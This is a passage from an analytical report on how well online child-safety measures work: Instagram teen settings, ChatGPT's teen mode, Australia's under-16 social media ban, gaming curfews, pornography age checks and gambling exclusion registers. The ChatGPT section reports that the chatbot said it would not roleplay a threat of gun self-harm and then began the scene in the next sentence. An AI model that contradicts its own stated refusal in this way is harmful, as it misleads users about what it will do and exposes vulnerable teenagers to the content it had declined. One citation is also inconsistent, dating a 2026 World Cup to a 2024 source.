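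Sensitive content was the worst area, with all eight tools rated red. Instagram still recommended sexual and violent videos and self-harm posts to accounts on the strictest setting. Of the 24 tools against bullying and unwanted contact, 13 were rated red and five green. In March, an adult account could message a teenager who didn't follow it, four years after Meta had announced a block on such messages. The block worked by the second round of tests.

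Meta rejected the findings. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the review misstated how the tools work, Horwitz reported for Reuters. Stone also said teenagers with these protections had seen less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact.

Both sides could be right. If a filter removed 80% of sensitive posts, teenagers would see far fewer of them, but testers would still find some and could reasonably rate the filter red. Figures from before and after Meta moved teenagers into the new accounts would help settle the question. Fairplay argues that Meta could easily measure and publish the effect.

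Meta later commissioned its own test from Alice, an online safety company. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) reported that accounts on Instagram's default teen setting saw 68% less mature content than accounts in a competitor's teen version. Accounts on a stricter optional setting saw 96% less, according to PPC Land's *Meta's 13+ content shield goes global* (2026). Alice also confirmed that teenagers could not choose a looser setting without a parent's permission. It found two gaps, including a missing rule on videos of people riding on the outside of moving cars, and Meta closed both.

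Alice compared Instagram with an unnamed competitor, so the result depends on how bad the competitor was. Comparing teen and adult accounts on Instagram would better measure the effect of the teen setting. Alice also used Meta's own guidelines to decide what counted as mature, so the test couldn't show whether those guidelines are too loose. Alice's results don't contradict Béjar's, because Meta revised its content rules between the two tests.

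Meta has also asked parents to judge what Facebook recommends to teenagers. In April 2026, fewer than 2% of the posts were considered inappropriate by a majority of the parents surveyed. If the figure were 1%, a teenager who scrolled past 300 posts in an evening would see about three inappropriate ones. This measure also leaves out any post that 45% of parents objected to.

Teenagers can report experiences that researchers using test accounts can miss. Alter (2025), in *Instagram Promised to Become Safer For Teens. Researchers Say It's Not Working*, describes a survey by three advocacy groups in which nearly 60% of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had encountered unsafe content and unwanted messages on Instagram in the previous six months. Meta called the report on the survey "deeply subjective". The survey had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether these teenagers would have fared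 worse without Teen Accounts.

### Changing only the age

If a service shows many unsuitable videos to a test account registered to a 13-year-old, it may be ignoring the user's age, or it may already be showing fewer than it would show an adult. Running an adult account alongside the child's can show which.

*Teen Experiences on Social Media*, an earlier and very small test, used accounts for invented users aged 13 and 23. Laura Edelson, who co-directs Cybersecurity for Democracy, watched sexually suggestive videos to the end and skipped quickly past most others, then scored the videos that appeared on a scale from 0 to 2. On Instagram's Reels, the average was 1.35 for the teenager and 1.5 for the adult. On TikTok, it was 0.05 and 0.54. TikTok's age setting seemed to remove nearly all sexually suggestive videos, while Instagram's seemed to make little difference.

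Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, using 20 accounts, half aged 13 and half aged 18. Each account watched 300 short videos for about 20 seconds each, without liking or commenting. Some accounts only scrolled. Others stopped twice to search, first for ordinary words such as "football" and then for riskier ones such as "fasting". The researchers labelled each video as harmful or not, and a second person checked every video labelled harmful.

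| Share of videos labelled harmful | Age 13 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, scrolling only | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Instagram, scrolling only | 14.2% | 8.2% |
| TikTok, scrolling only | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| YouTube, with searches | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| TikTok, with searches | 7.8% | 4.7% |

The abstract gives a total of 3,000 videos, but 20 accounts watching 300 each would make 6,000, and the percentages fit the larger number.

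In four of the five comparisons, the 13-year-olds' accounts saw more harmful videos than the adults' accounts, the opposite of what an age-based protection should achieve. Eltaher and colleagues suggest that recommendation systems favour whatever keeps people watching, and that younger users may engage more with extreme videos. The test accounts all behaved alike, so their own habits can't explain the gap, but a service might have shown the younger accounts what other 13-year-olds watch.

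Most of the extra videos were ones the researchers rated low-severity, such as a comedian joking about political revolutions or a parody of a controversial podcaster. Their breakdown by severity implies that the younger accounts saw about 24 videos of medium or high severity and the older ones about 20, out of roughly 3,000 each. The 13-year-old accounts therefore saw about as much serious material as the adult ones, although reducing it is the main purpose of a teen setting.

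YouTube's large gap may be partly chance. All its accounts began by scrolling through 100 videos. In that stretch, the 13-year-olds' accounts that would later search saw 7% harmful videos, the same as the matching adult accounts. The 13-year-olds' accounts that only scrolled averaged 15% over all 300 videos. Either their feeds got worse later, or YouTube gave the two pairs different feeds. With only two accounts in each group, one unusual feed can change the result a lot.

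The comparison also depends on parental settings. YouTube asked for a parent to supervise the 13-year-olds' accounts, and the researchers chose the least restrictive option to imitate a child with little oversight. The results therefore show the effect of a younger age when a parent allows nearly everything. Stricter settings might have produced a very different feed.

### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

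The ChatGPT tests compared results from before and after OpenAI announced the teen mode on 18 August 2026, rather than results for two ages. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that testers from Common Sense Media sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the announcement and half after.

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The testers sent these prompts from accounts with a stated age of 13 and a linked parent.

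| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Suggested a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT therefore missed 26% of the referrals that the psychiatrists wanted, compared with 23% before. That is a difference of about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotlines is larger, but the teen mode may not have caused it. The Institute acknowledges that any change to the underlying model between the two rounds would also have affected the results.

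The changes varied by topic. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% before the launch to 3% after it for depression, rose from 4% to 58% for substance use, and fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. In both rounds, 88% of replies about suicide and self-harm offered some kind of resource. ChatGPT also gave unneeded crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD.

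OpenAI disputes the overall picture. Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, reports OpenAI's statement that larger-scale data shows more hotline resources reaching under-18s over the period of the tests. That could be true even if the Institute is right. ChatGPT might show more hotlines because more teenagers ask about drugs, or because it offers hotlines when nobody is in crisis, while offering them in a smaller share of real crises. To compare the two claims, outsiders would need to know how many of OpenAI's conversations called for a hotline.

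The two sides disagree most about parental alerts. The new accounts mentioned earlier never produced an alert, though testers used them to play four girls aged 13 to 17 in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. All four alerts came from two accounts that the testers had used for weeks. One account produced two alerts before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other produced two after the launch, each within an hour of tests on the topic. Together, these two accounts had sent nearly 800 prompts that called for a crisis resource.

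The Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious any one exchange is. This is plausible, but the accounts differed in other ways too. Those that produced alerts were paid accounts and had probably been linked to a parent for much longer than the new accounts, which were free.

OpenAI blames the test results on a delay of about three hours before alerts start working on newly linked accounts. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), it says most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active.

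Some of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours, so the delay can't explain every missing alert, but the Institute doesn't say how many accounts had passed that point. A system that catches half of such cases would, by chance, miss all of them about once in 16 attempts if there were four such accounts, but only about once in 1,000 if there were ten.

A better test would be to link an account, use it for a week of ordinary homework questions and then disclose a crisis once, in plain words. This would help distinguish a link that is slow to take effect from a system that needs a history of sensitive conversations. The Institute warns that a teenager with this kind of account may be no better protected than one with a new account, but it reports no test of this.

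The testers also checked whether ChatGPT would detect a child who had registered as an adult. Using several accounts with a stated age of 19, they sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, during and outside school hours. They mentioned puberty, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies, but the accounts never moved to teen mode.

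OpenAI says that age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately uses several signals instead of accepting the age a user gives. In the meantime, it gives users some extra protection, though less than the teen mode offers. The testers saw no change in safeguards. Their test lasted seven days, so it can't show what would have happened by day 14, but two weeks is a long time to leave a child in the adult version after she has given her age.

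OpenAI could apply the teen rules as soon as a user plausibly says she is 13, then lift them if other signals point to an adult. Someone who types "I'm 13" might be writing a story or quoting a pupil, but protection added by mistake is easy to remove.

Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses its industry funding and says that it has complete editorial independence. In January 2026, OpenAI also backed a child-safety proposal that Common Sense Media (2026) had written for Californian voters. The Institute gave ChatGPT the worst of its five ratings despite these ties, which might be expected to soften its verdict. Its advocacy could instead make the verdict harsher. The evaluation is also weaker because the Institute didn't measure how often its raters agreed.

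### Which layer failed

The testers found three kinds of failure. A service can put someone in the wrong account, apply weak rules to the right account, or miss what is happening in a conversation or search.

| Layer | Examples from the tests | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong account | ChatGPT users who said they were 13 stayed in the adult version; children under 13 had public Instagram accounts | Faster or more accurate age checks |
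| Right account, weak rules | Instagram suggested that teenagers follow adult strangers, who could then message them; a teenager could escape the hours when a parent had blocked ChatGPT by changing her device's time zone | Closing the gap in the rule |
| Missed conversation or search | Instagram delivered an abusive message telling a teenager to kill herself, without filtering it or warning her | Better detection |

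Improving one safeguard may not fix the gaps in another. A perfect age check would put every 13-year-old into a Teen Account, where Instagram could still suggest adult strangers. Better abuse detection wouldn't help with that either, because a stranger's first message can be polite.

Some rules are deliberately easy to bypass. Parents can set Study Hours in ChatGPT, during which new chats begin in a tutoring mode, but a teenager can turn that mode off for a chat by deleting a short prefix. OpenAI told Axios that it had wanted a flexible feature rather than a lock, though a parent who expected a lock would still be disappointed.

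In other cases, the service recognised the problem but didn't act on it properly. When a tester misspelled a search about starving herself, Instagram's AI assistant identified it as concerning an eating disorder, but the search results on the same screen recommended accounts with eating-disorder content. ChatGPT recognised that a user was 13 but didn't change her account. It also told one tester that it wouldn't roleplay someone threatening to harm themselves with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence. A more sensitive classifier wouldn't fix any of these failures, because the service had already recognised the problem in each case.

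Weak rules probably caused most of the missed crisis referrals. After the launch, 94% of replies to the 201 prompts encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult, so ChatGPT had usually detected a problem. The psychiatrists wanted it to name a professional service as well. Clearer instructions about when to name one might help more than better detection.

The missing parental alerts are harder to explain. The account link might not have been active, the classifier might have missed the conversation, or a human reviewer might have decided against an alert. Testers can't distinguish these cases from outside, because no alert arrives in any of them. The Institute has asked OpenAI to publish what triggers an alert and how long one should take to arrive, which would let testers rule out some of these explanations.

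## What happened when laws limited access by age

Laws that limit access by age can let researchers study what real children do when a service shuts them out, which test accounts can't show. Such a law can serve as a *natural experiment*, an event that changes the rules for some people but not others, so researchers can compare the two groups without assigning anyone to them.

An age limit can affect whether a child has an account, uses the service, or is harmed by it, but a change in one of these may have little effect on the others. A girl who loses her YouTube account can still watch videos without logging in, and a boy who leaves TikTok may meet the same bullies in a group chat.

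### Australia's ban after three months

Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025 and covers ten platforms, including YouTube, Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. It does not cover messaging services or online games, and parents cannot opt their children out, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The law penalizes the companies but not children or their parents.

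The eSafety Commissioner surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, shortly before the ban and again in March and April 2026.

| | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media, among those whose child had | 23.3% | 33.3% |

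After the ban, the share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using the restricted platforms fell by only about a twentieth. About 13% of the children had an account before the ban but not after it, and more than three-quarters of this group still used a restricted platform without one. Another 5% had an account after the ban but not before.

YouTube explains part of the difference because it is so popular and doesn't require an account. The share of children with a YouTube account fell from 33.2% to 23.3%, while the share watching fell only from 78.0% to 73.6%. But on TikTok, too, account holding fell from 28.2% to 21.7% while use barely moved, from 35.8% to 34.6%. About three in five children said they used social media at least daily, both before and after the ban.

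The survey found no change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, wellbeing or psychological distress. Of the children surveyed, 65.4% said the ban had no effect on them, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Before the ban, 43.8% had expected a negative effect, more than twice the share who later reported one. Some who lost out described missing group chats about sport or homework, while other children were glad to feel less pressure to be online.

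Three months is a short time for mental health to change. The follow-up also didn't cover bullying, unwanted contact or disturbing videos, so it can't show whether children encountered them less often.

According to the Australian Government's compliance update of March 2026, complaints to the regulator about cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving under-16s' accounts showed no notable change in January and February from a year earlier. This is only a rough indication, because complaints depend on children's willingness to come forward. A girl who thinks she could lose her account by reporting a bully may say nothing, even though the regulator promises not to alert the platform.

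In *Australia social media ban*, a survey by FOSI, an online safety organisation, 58% of children and 62% of parents agreed that the ban was helping children's mental health. This result is much more positive than the regulator's survey but doesn't contradict it, because people can believe that a law is helping children in general even if nothing has changed in their own family. The regulator's survey is better evidence of harm or benefit because the regulator asked repeatedly about each child's own sleep and mood.

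### What parents stopped seeing

The increase in unaware parents is the most worrying change in the eSafety survey. It appeared only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12. The survey doesn't explain the increase, but some parents may have assumed that the ban had worked, and some children may have become more secretive. Either way, a parent who doesn't know that her daughter uses Snapchat is less likely to notice when something goes wrong there.

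This also affects how much we can trust what parents tell researchers about the ban. In a separate government survey of 898 parents in January and February 2026, the share who said their child had an account fell by 18 percentage points, from 49.7% to 31.3%, compared with a ten-point drop in the children's own answers. The surveys covered slightly different ages and dates, but we would expect a gap like this if some parents no longer knew about their children's accounts.

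Children's answers can also be misleading, because some children may have become less willing to admit to an account they aren't supposed to have. That would make the ban look more effective than it was.

Some online activity may have shifted elsewhere. The share of children using messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share using Pinterest, which the ban doesn't cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Reddit use also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, even though the ban covers it. The survey found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots.

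The time of year could account for some of these changes. The first survey ran from near the end of the school year into the summer holidays, and the second took place in autumn. Children also reported doing more homework at the second survey, which probably had nothing to do with social media. Everyone in the analysis was under 16, so there was no group unaffected by the ban to compare them with.

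### Comparing teenagers on either side of 16

Older teenagers can provide that comparison. A girl aged 15 years and 11 months is much like a girl aged 16 years and one month, except that the ban applies only to the younger girl. Social media use normally changes gradually with age, so if the ban works, use should jump at 16.

Researchers call this method *regression discontinuity*. They plot each teenager's use against her exact age and fit one line to the under-16s and another to the over-16s. The gap between the two lines at the 16th birthday is the estimated effect of the ban. They give the most weight to teenagers nearest to 16 and leave out those too far from it, because a 12-year-old's use is weak evidence of what happens at 16.

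In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, published in the BMJ, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) recruited 436 teenagers aged 12 to 16 before the ban and surveyed 408 of them again about three months after it began. More than 85% of the under-16s had used a restricted platform in the previous week, most of them through their own account.

The estimated gap in daily social media use at age 16 was five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The result is consistent with both a ban that nearly ended daily use and one that did nothing. News reports that the study found no effect are easy to misread, because it could have missed a very large one.

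The main problem was that the study had too few teenagers near the age limit. The analysis of daily use covered people within about 225 days of turning 16, with 49 below that age and 38 above it. Even a simple comparison of percentages in groups that small would have a margin of error of about 17 points, and estimating the gap between two fitted lines is less precise. Barnes and colleagues had planned for a sample that could reliably detect a difference of 45 points. A ban that led one teenager in ten to give up daily social media use would be a considerable success, but this study had almost no chance of detecting an effect of that size.

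In Australia, 16 is also the age of consent in most states and the age at which teenagers can get a learner driver's licence. Either could affect how much they use social media. The teenagers above and below 16 also differed in socioeconomic status, which shouldn't happen if the two groups are alike in everything but age.

The study also used each teenager's age at the second survey, so someone who had turned 16 in February counted as unaffected, even though the ban had applied to her from December. If birthdays were evenly spread, about 40% of the over-16s in the analysis of daily use would be in this position. Any of them who had lost an account and not yet reopened it would make the ban look less effective than it was.

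The method can also miss effects that spread between friends. If a 16-year-old loses interest in Snapchat because her younger friends have left, use falls on both sides of the age cutoff and there is no jump to measure. In the eSafety survey, the share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%.

The study's simple before-and-after figures offer a hint of an effect.

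| Age at second survey | Used social media daily, before and after | Used a restricted platform daily, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | 51%, 49% | 60%, 52% |
| 14–15 | 78%, 69% | 77%, 65% |
| 16 and over | 80%, 89% | 89%, 85% |

Daily social media use fell by nine points among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose by nine among older teenagers, a difference of 18 points. For daily use of the restricted platforms, which is closer to what the law targets, the difference was only eight points and could easily be due to chance.

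The two measures are also inconsistent. Before the ban, 89% of the oldest group said they used a restricted platform every day, but only 80% said they used social media every day. Perhaps some don't think of YouTube as social media. Such inconsistent answers make an effect of a few percentage points hard to detect.

### Whether Australia really tested an age limit

Defenders of the ban can reply that the platforms barely enforced it, so these studies don't show what an age limit can do. The eSafety survey supports this reply. Among children who still had an account, 50.2% said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said the account listed their age as 16 or over, and only 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Children could give more than one reason.

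Many of the checks that took place were weak. The most common one in the BMJ study was a question about the user's age. Among children who used restricted platforms, 24% of 12- and 13-year-olds and 39% of 14- and 15-year-olds reported being asked this. Only 13% of the younger group and 27% of the older group had been asked for a selfie or other picture.

The government's compliance update describes other failures:

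- At least one platform invited children who had already given an age under 16 to take a check that could raise it.
- Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although recommended practice is no more than five.
- Most did not apply firm age checks at or near sign-up.
- Some required parents who reported their own child's account to prove the relationship, for example with a lawyer's letter.

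Deliberate evasion was less common than inaction by the platforms. Among children who kept an account, 12% said they had got round an age check, for example by using someone else's identity document, 10.9% had help from a parent, and 7.4% had used a *VPN*, a service that can hide which country a user is in. In the BMJ study, 15% to 19% of under-16s on the restricted platforms had used a fake account, and 9% to 29% had used someone else's. These rates might rise if enforcement improved, because children who are never asked their age have no need to evade a check.

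Weak enforcement can hide even a large effect on the children who lose access. Suppose losing every account cut daily use from 80% to 40%. If only 13% of children lost every account, daily use across all children would fall by about five points, which would be hard to detect in most of the Australian studies. There is therefore little evidence so far about what happens to a child who is actually kept off social media.

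However, poor enforcement is part of the result for a government considering a similar law. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their users. Even checking everyone would not be enough if the checks were as inaccurate as the face scans in the Australian trial described earlier.

A survey by the research company Pureprofile illustrates both problems. AdNews' *Most under 16's remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports that, six months into the ban, only 31% of children had ever had a face scan to check their age, and close to half of those said they could pass as over 16. The scans seem to have stopped only about one child in six. If every child had been scanned and the same proportion had passed, the scans would still have stopped only about half. Pureprofile surveys commercial panels, so its figures are only a rough guide.

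### Later surveys and enforcement

The eSafety Commissioner scheduled a six-month survey for June and July 2026, with more questions about online harm, and a twelve-month survey for November and December. The BMJ researchers planned to survey their participants again in December.

Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a JAMA Pediatrics study that used data from July 2026. The results suggest that age checks were still far from universal. Of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, only 60 had received an age-verification request. Although 57 had lost an account, 105 had kept or created one, so at least 26 were in both groups. The teenagers' daily use was similar to that of another group surveyed in February 2024. The sample was small, and habits could have changed over those two years for other reasons, but there is no sign in these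 results that the ban had become much more effective by July.

Companies' removal figures look more impressive. The platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and more than 300,000 others by March. Meta said in August that it had removed over 750,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram. The total had reached 1,536,000 by December, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

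Meta's total roughly doubled in about four months, which suggests that it was looking harder, as it says it was. But one child can have several accounts, some of them unused, and a child who loses an account and opens another can be counted twice. The rise could mean that more children are losing access, or that the same children keep coming back.

The regulator has been investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube since March 2026. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the communications minister, Anika Wells, said in October that she expected all five to face action in the Federal Court, but that the regulator had not yet filed a case. The government has given the regulator power to demand documents and question current and former employees. Citing Bloomberg, 凤凰网 reported that the maximum fine had doubled to A$109.2 million. Two weeks later, ABC News' *Australia's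 highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) still gave the old figure of A$49.5 million.

Meta argues that the app store or the phone's operating system should establish each user's age and pass it to every app. That would stop children from trying one platform after another until they found a lenient one, but a mistake about a child's or an adult's age could then affect them in every app. According to the compliance update, some platforms had called for app stores to do more but had not adopted the age signals that app stores already offered.

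### Gaming limits in China and South Korea

From November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Players had to register under their real names so that companies could apply the limits.

Zendle and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, examined records of more than seven billion hours of play rather than relying on players' own reports. Heavy gaming did not fall after China's playtime limits took effect. The average account was 1.14 times as likely as before to show heavy play in a given week.

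The records didn't include players' ages, however, so the study measured heavy gaming among children and adults together. If children made up a tenth of heavy players and the rules cut their number in half, the total would fall by only 5%, which a general rise in gaming could easily hide. The study is good evidence against a large fall in heavy gaming overall, but it can't show how much children played. It also didn't measure harm, and many people who play for long hours are perfectly well.

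In 2021, China tightened its limit on online gaming by under-18s to one hour in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent, the country's largest games company, reported that under-18s' share of the time spent on its games in China fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the limit had a very large effect.

But Tencent can count only the players it knows to be children. If a boy plays on his grandmother's account, his play is counted as hers. Tencent's figures therefore show that the limit worked on children's registered accounts, but not how much children played on other people's. Zendle and colleagues' records would include play on a borrowed account but couldn't identify the child. Measuring children's play across both kinds of account would take a survey of children, or records from their own devices.

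Under a South Korean law in force from 2011, companies had to block under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. The law aimed to improve sleep as well as reduce gaming, so this is one of the few cases where researchers have measured something close to harm. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used national surveys of teenagers and concluded that the law made no practically meaningful difference to how long they spent online or slept.

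One possible reason is that teenagers had other ways to stay up late. The law did not cover most mobile games, and smartphones spread quickly after 2011. A teenager who couldn't play on a computer at one in the morning could watch videos or play on a phone.

The average also hides any benefit to the few teenagers the law was mainly for. If one in ten played past midnight, and the law gave each of them another half an hour of sleep, average sleep would rise by only three minutes. That increase would look trivial in a national survey, even though the extra half hour could matter a lot to a 14-year-old. The Korean evidence shows that the law didn't change how teenagers in general slept, but it doesn't show that the law helped nobody.

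South Korea abolished the law effective January 2022 but kept a scheme that lets teenagers and their parents request limits at hours they choose. The scheme reaches only families who already see a problem, much as self-exclusion does with gamblers.

### Where visitors to pornography sites went

Pornography sites are a test of what happens when an age check is harder to ignore. Many American states have passed laws requiring these sites to verify that visitors are adults. Some large sites responded by blocking visitors from those states, and other sites did not comply.

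Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, estimated how the laws affected Google searches. They compared each state that passed a law with a combination of states without one that had followed similar trends beforehand, and took the difference that emerged afterwards as the law's effect. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48%. Searches for VPNs rose by 24%.

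The first two figures are percentages of different totals, so they don't mean that nearly everyone who left one site went to the other. If the first site had started with 100 searches and the second with 60, the first would have lost 51 and the second gained 29. People who typed in a web address or gave up wouldn't appear in either figure. But the rise is large enough to show that many people looked for a site without a check.

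The United Kingdom has required age checks on pornography since July 2025. Barnes and colleagues cite estimates that visits to pornography sites fell by 30% to 50% afterwards, and that VPN subscriptions rose by more than 1,000% in some cases. The true fall in visits was probably smaller, because British visitors who use a VPN to appear to be in another country are missing from the British figures. A 1,000% rise in VPN subscriptions means eleven times as many as before, which may still be a small number if few people had been signing up.

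The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that sites without the new age checks were gaining British visitors while sites with them were losing visitors. A regulator can pursue the sites that ignore the law, but until it does, those sites benefit by drawing visitors away from the ones that comply.

British pornography sites lost far more visitors than Australia's social media platforms seem to have lost young users. This supports the argument that Australia's ban had little effect because so few children faced a proper check. But people also use the two kinds of service differently. Someone can visit a pornography site alone and switch to another in seconds, whereas a teenager uses Snapchat because her friends are there. She would find it harder to give up, but if her whole group of friends lost access at once, they would also find it harder to replace.

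None of the search or traffic data shows who stopped visiting. An adult who refuses to upload his passport and a 13-year-old who fails the check both appear as one fewer visitor. Adults probably made up most of the original audience, so traffic could fall by 40% even if every child got around the check, or by very little if every child stopped visiting and the adults stayed.

These laws could reduce harm or increase it. A child who comes across pornography by accident is unlikely to look for another site after meeting an age check, so she may well benefit. A determined 16-year-old may end up on a site that ignores the age-check law and perhaps also the rules on violent or non-consensual videos. To find out which happens more often, researchers would need to ask children what they have seen, before and after the checks begin, and compare their answers with those of children in places without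 such a law.

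## What online gambling shows about exclusion registers and monitoring of play

Online gambling is the closest long-running comparison, because companies have used both designs on the same customers for years. In Britain, Sweden and Germany, licensed online companies must turn away anyone on a national exclusion register and monitor how their customers play for signs of trouble. Because these companies know who holds each account and record every deposit, bet and withdrawal, researchers can see what people did after a safeguard took effect, which is rarely possible with chatbots or social media.

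### How a register recognises someone

Gamstop, the British register described earlier, only matches identity details and does not monitor how people play. At first, companies could choose whether to join, so someone turned away by one company could try another. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the national online self-exclusion scheme* (Clifford, Theobald and Arora, 2021) dates compulsory membership to April 2020.

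Sweden opened its register, Spelpaus ("gambling break"), in January 2019. A government authority runs it, and it covers physical casinos and betting shops as well as websites. Licensed companies check the register at every attempt to log in, according to Håkansson and Komzia (2023) in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*. Meyer (2025) reports in *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* that companies sent Germany's register, OASIS, about 1.124 billion queries in 2024, or about 36 a second.

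Even with perfect matching, an excluded person can still play on someone else's account or on an unlicensed site that never checks the register.

### What British users report

Gamstop commissioned the 2021 evaluation by Clifford and colleagues. About 3,300 users answered questions about their backgrounds, 1,700 answered a separate survey about the scheme's effects, and 41 gave interviews. In the survey on effects, 82% said they had stopped or reduced their gambling since registering, 84% felt safer from gambling harm and 70% reported less anxiety and stress.

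The evaluation is inconsistent about what the 82% covers. One passage applies it to gambling in general, and another only to online gambling on British-regulated websites. Those sites must turn registered people away, so under the narrower definition the figure for a perfect register would be close to 100%, falling short only because some people had already stopped before they signed up.

The figure also depends on who chose to reply. The 1,700 replies came from about 1% of Gamstop's 170,000 registered users at the time. Someone who had gone back to gambling on an illegal site may have been less willing to fill in a survey from Gamstop. If people who had cut down were twice as likely to reply as people who hadn't, the true share would be about 69%. Clifford and colleagues give a margin of error below 5%, but that covers only random sampling error, not this bias.

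The survey also had no comparison group. People tend to register at a low point, often after heavy losses, and some would have cut down anyway. Gamstop's own data is consistent with this. During the 2026 World Cup, registrations typically fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day (Gamstop, 2024).

The polling company Ipsos ran a second evaluation, which Gamstop published in 2024. It found that 74% of respondents were satisfied and that respondents reported much less damage to their relationships, finances and health. It also relied on users' own accounts. *New research*, from GamCare, which runs Britain's National Gambling Helpline, describes a separate Ipsos study of British exclusion schemes. Ipsos interviewed 30 people nearly three years after first speaking to them. Most felt more in control, and there was little evidence that people barred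 from one kind of gambling had moved to another. But participants combined exclusion with talking therapy, blocking software and bank blocks, so the interviews can't show how much the register contributed. The study describes self-exclusion as a "speed bump", which seems about right because it slows people down without making gambling impossible.

Few British users admit to getting round the register. In the 2021 survey, 10% said they had used unlicensed sites. A later evaluation put the figure at around 8%, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market*. Some of these sites advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos" to attract people who have asked for help to stop. Gamstop counted 614,738 people under exclusion in 2026, 8% of whom would be about 49,000. The true number is probably higher, because people who have relapsed have reasons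 not to reply or admit it.

### Higher rates of evasion in Sweden

Swedish researchers have found much more gambling during self-exclusion. In May 2022, Håkansson and Komzia surveyed 1,505 members of a commercial web panel who had gambled in the past year. Nine per cent had used Spelpaus at some point, and 49% of those had gambled while excluded. In a 2020 survey of more frequent online gamblers, the figure was 38%.

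The 49% overstates evasion, because Spelpaus leaves out some gambling, such as lottery tickets sold in shops and certain casino tables in restaurants. A better guide is the 40 people who played online casino games while excluded, since licensed sites should have blocked them. They made up about 30% of the self-excluders. (The paper says that 82% of those who gambled during exclusion chose online casinos, but 40 out of 65 is 62%.)

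Even 30% may be too high for Spelpaus users in general. The survey included only people who had gambled in the past year, so it missed anyone who had signed up and then stopped gambling for more than a year. The British surveys probably had the opposite bias.

In the Swedish survey, 75 of the 198 people (38%) whose answers to a standard questionnaire indicated problem gambling had used Spelpaus, the voluntary register, at some time. That is a lot for a measure that depends on people recognising their own problem, but most had never used it.

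Patients at a gambling clinic in southern Sweden were much more likely to have signed up to the register, but it was less effective at keeping them from gambling. Håkansson and Åkesson (2022), in *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling*, reviewed the records of patients who sought treatment in the first eight months of 2021. Of the 74 with usable records, 60 had signed up to Spelpaus, and 41 of those had gambled anyway. Most of the 41 had used unlicensed websites. Nine had played under another person's identity or at an unlicensed venue.

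A clinic sees the people for whom self-exclusion wasn't enough, so its relapse rate doesn't apply to everyone who self-excludes. Another study of patient records, *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*, found that patients who gambled despite Spelpaus more often had other psychiatric conditions, which suggests that the register fails most often for people who are already worse off.

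Self-exclusion can reduce harm even when people breach it. A man who used to bet every night and now bets on an illegal site twice a year has breached his exclusion, but he may have avoided most of the harm. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a study in which gambling symptoms eased after six months of self-exclusion, though by less among the fifth of people who had tried to get round it.

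Operator records show a similar pattern. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2022) found that 4,451 online poker players spent less money and time on the site in the 12 months after their exclusion ended. The records cover only one website, though, so a player who had moved to a rival site would also appear to have cut back.

### Exclusion that somebody else imposes

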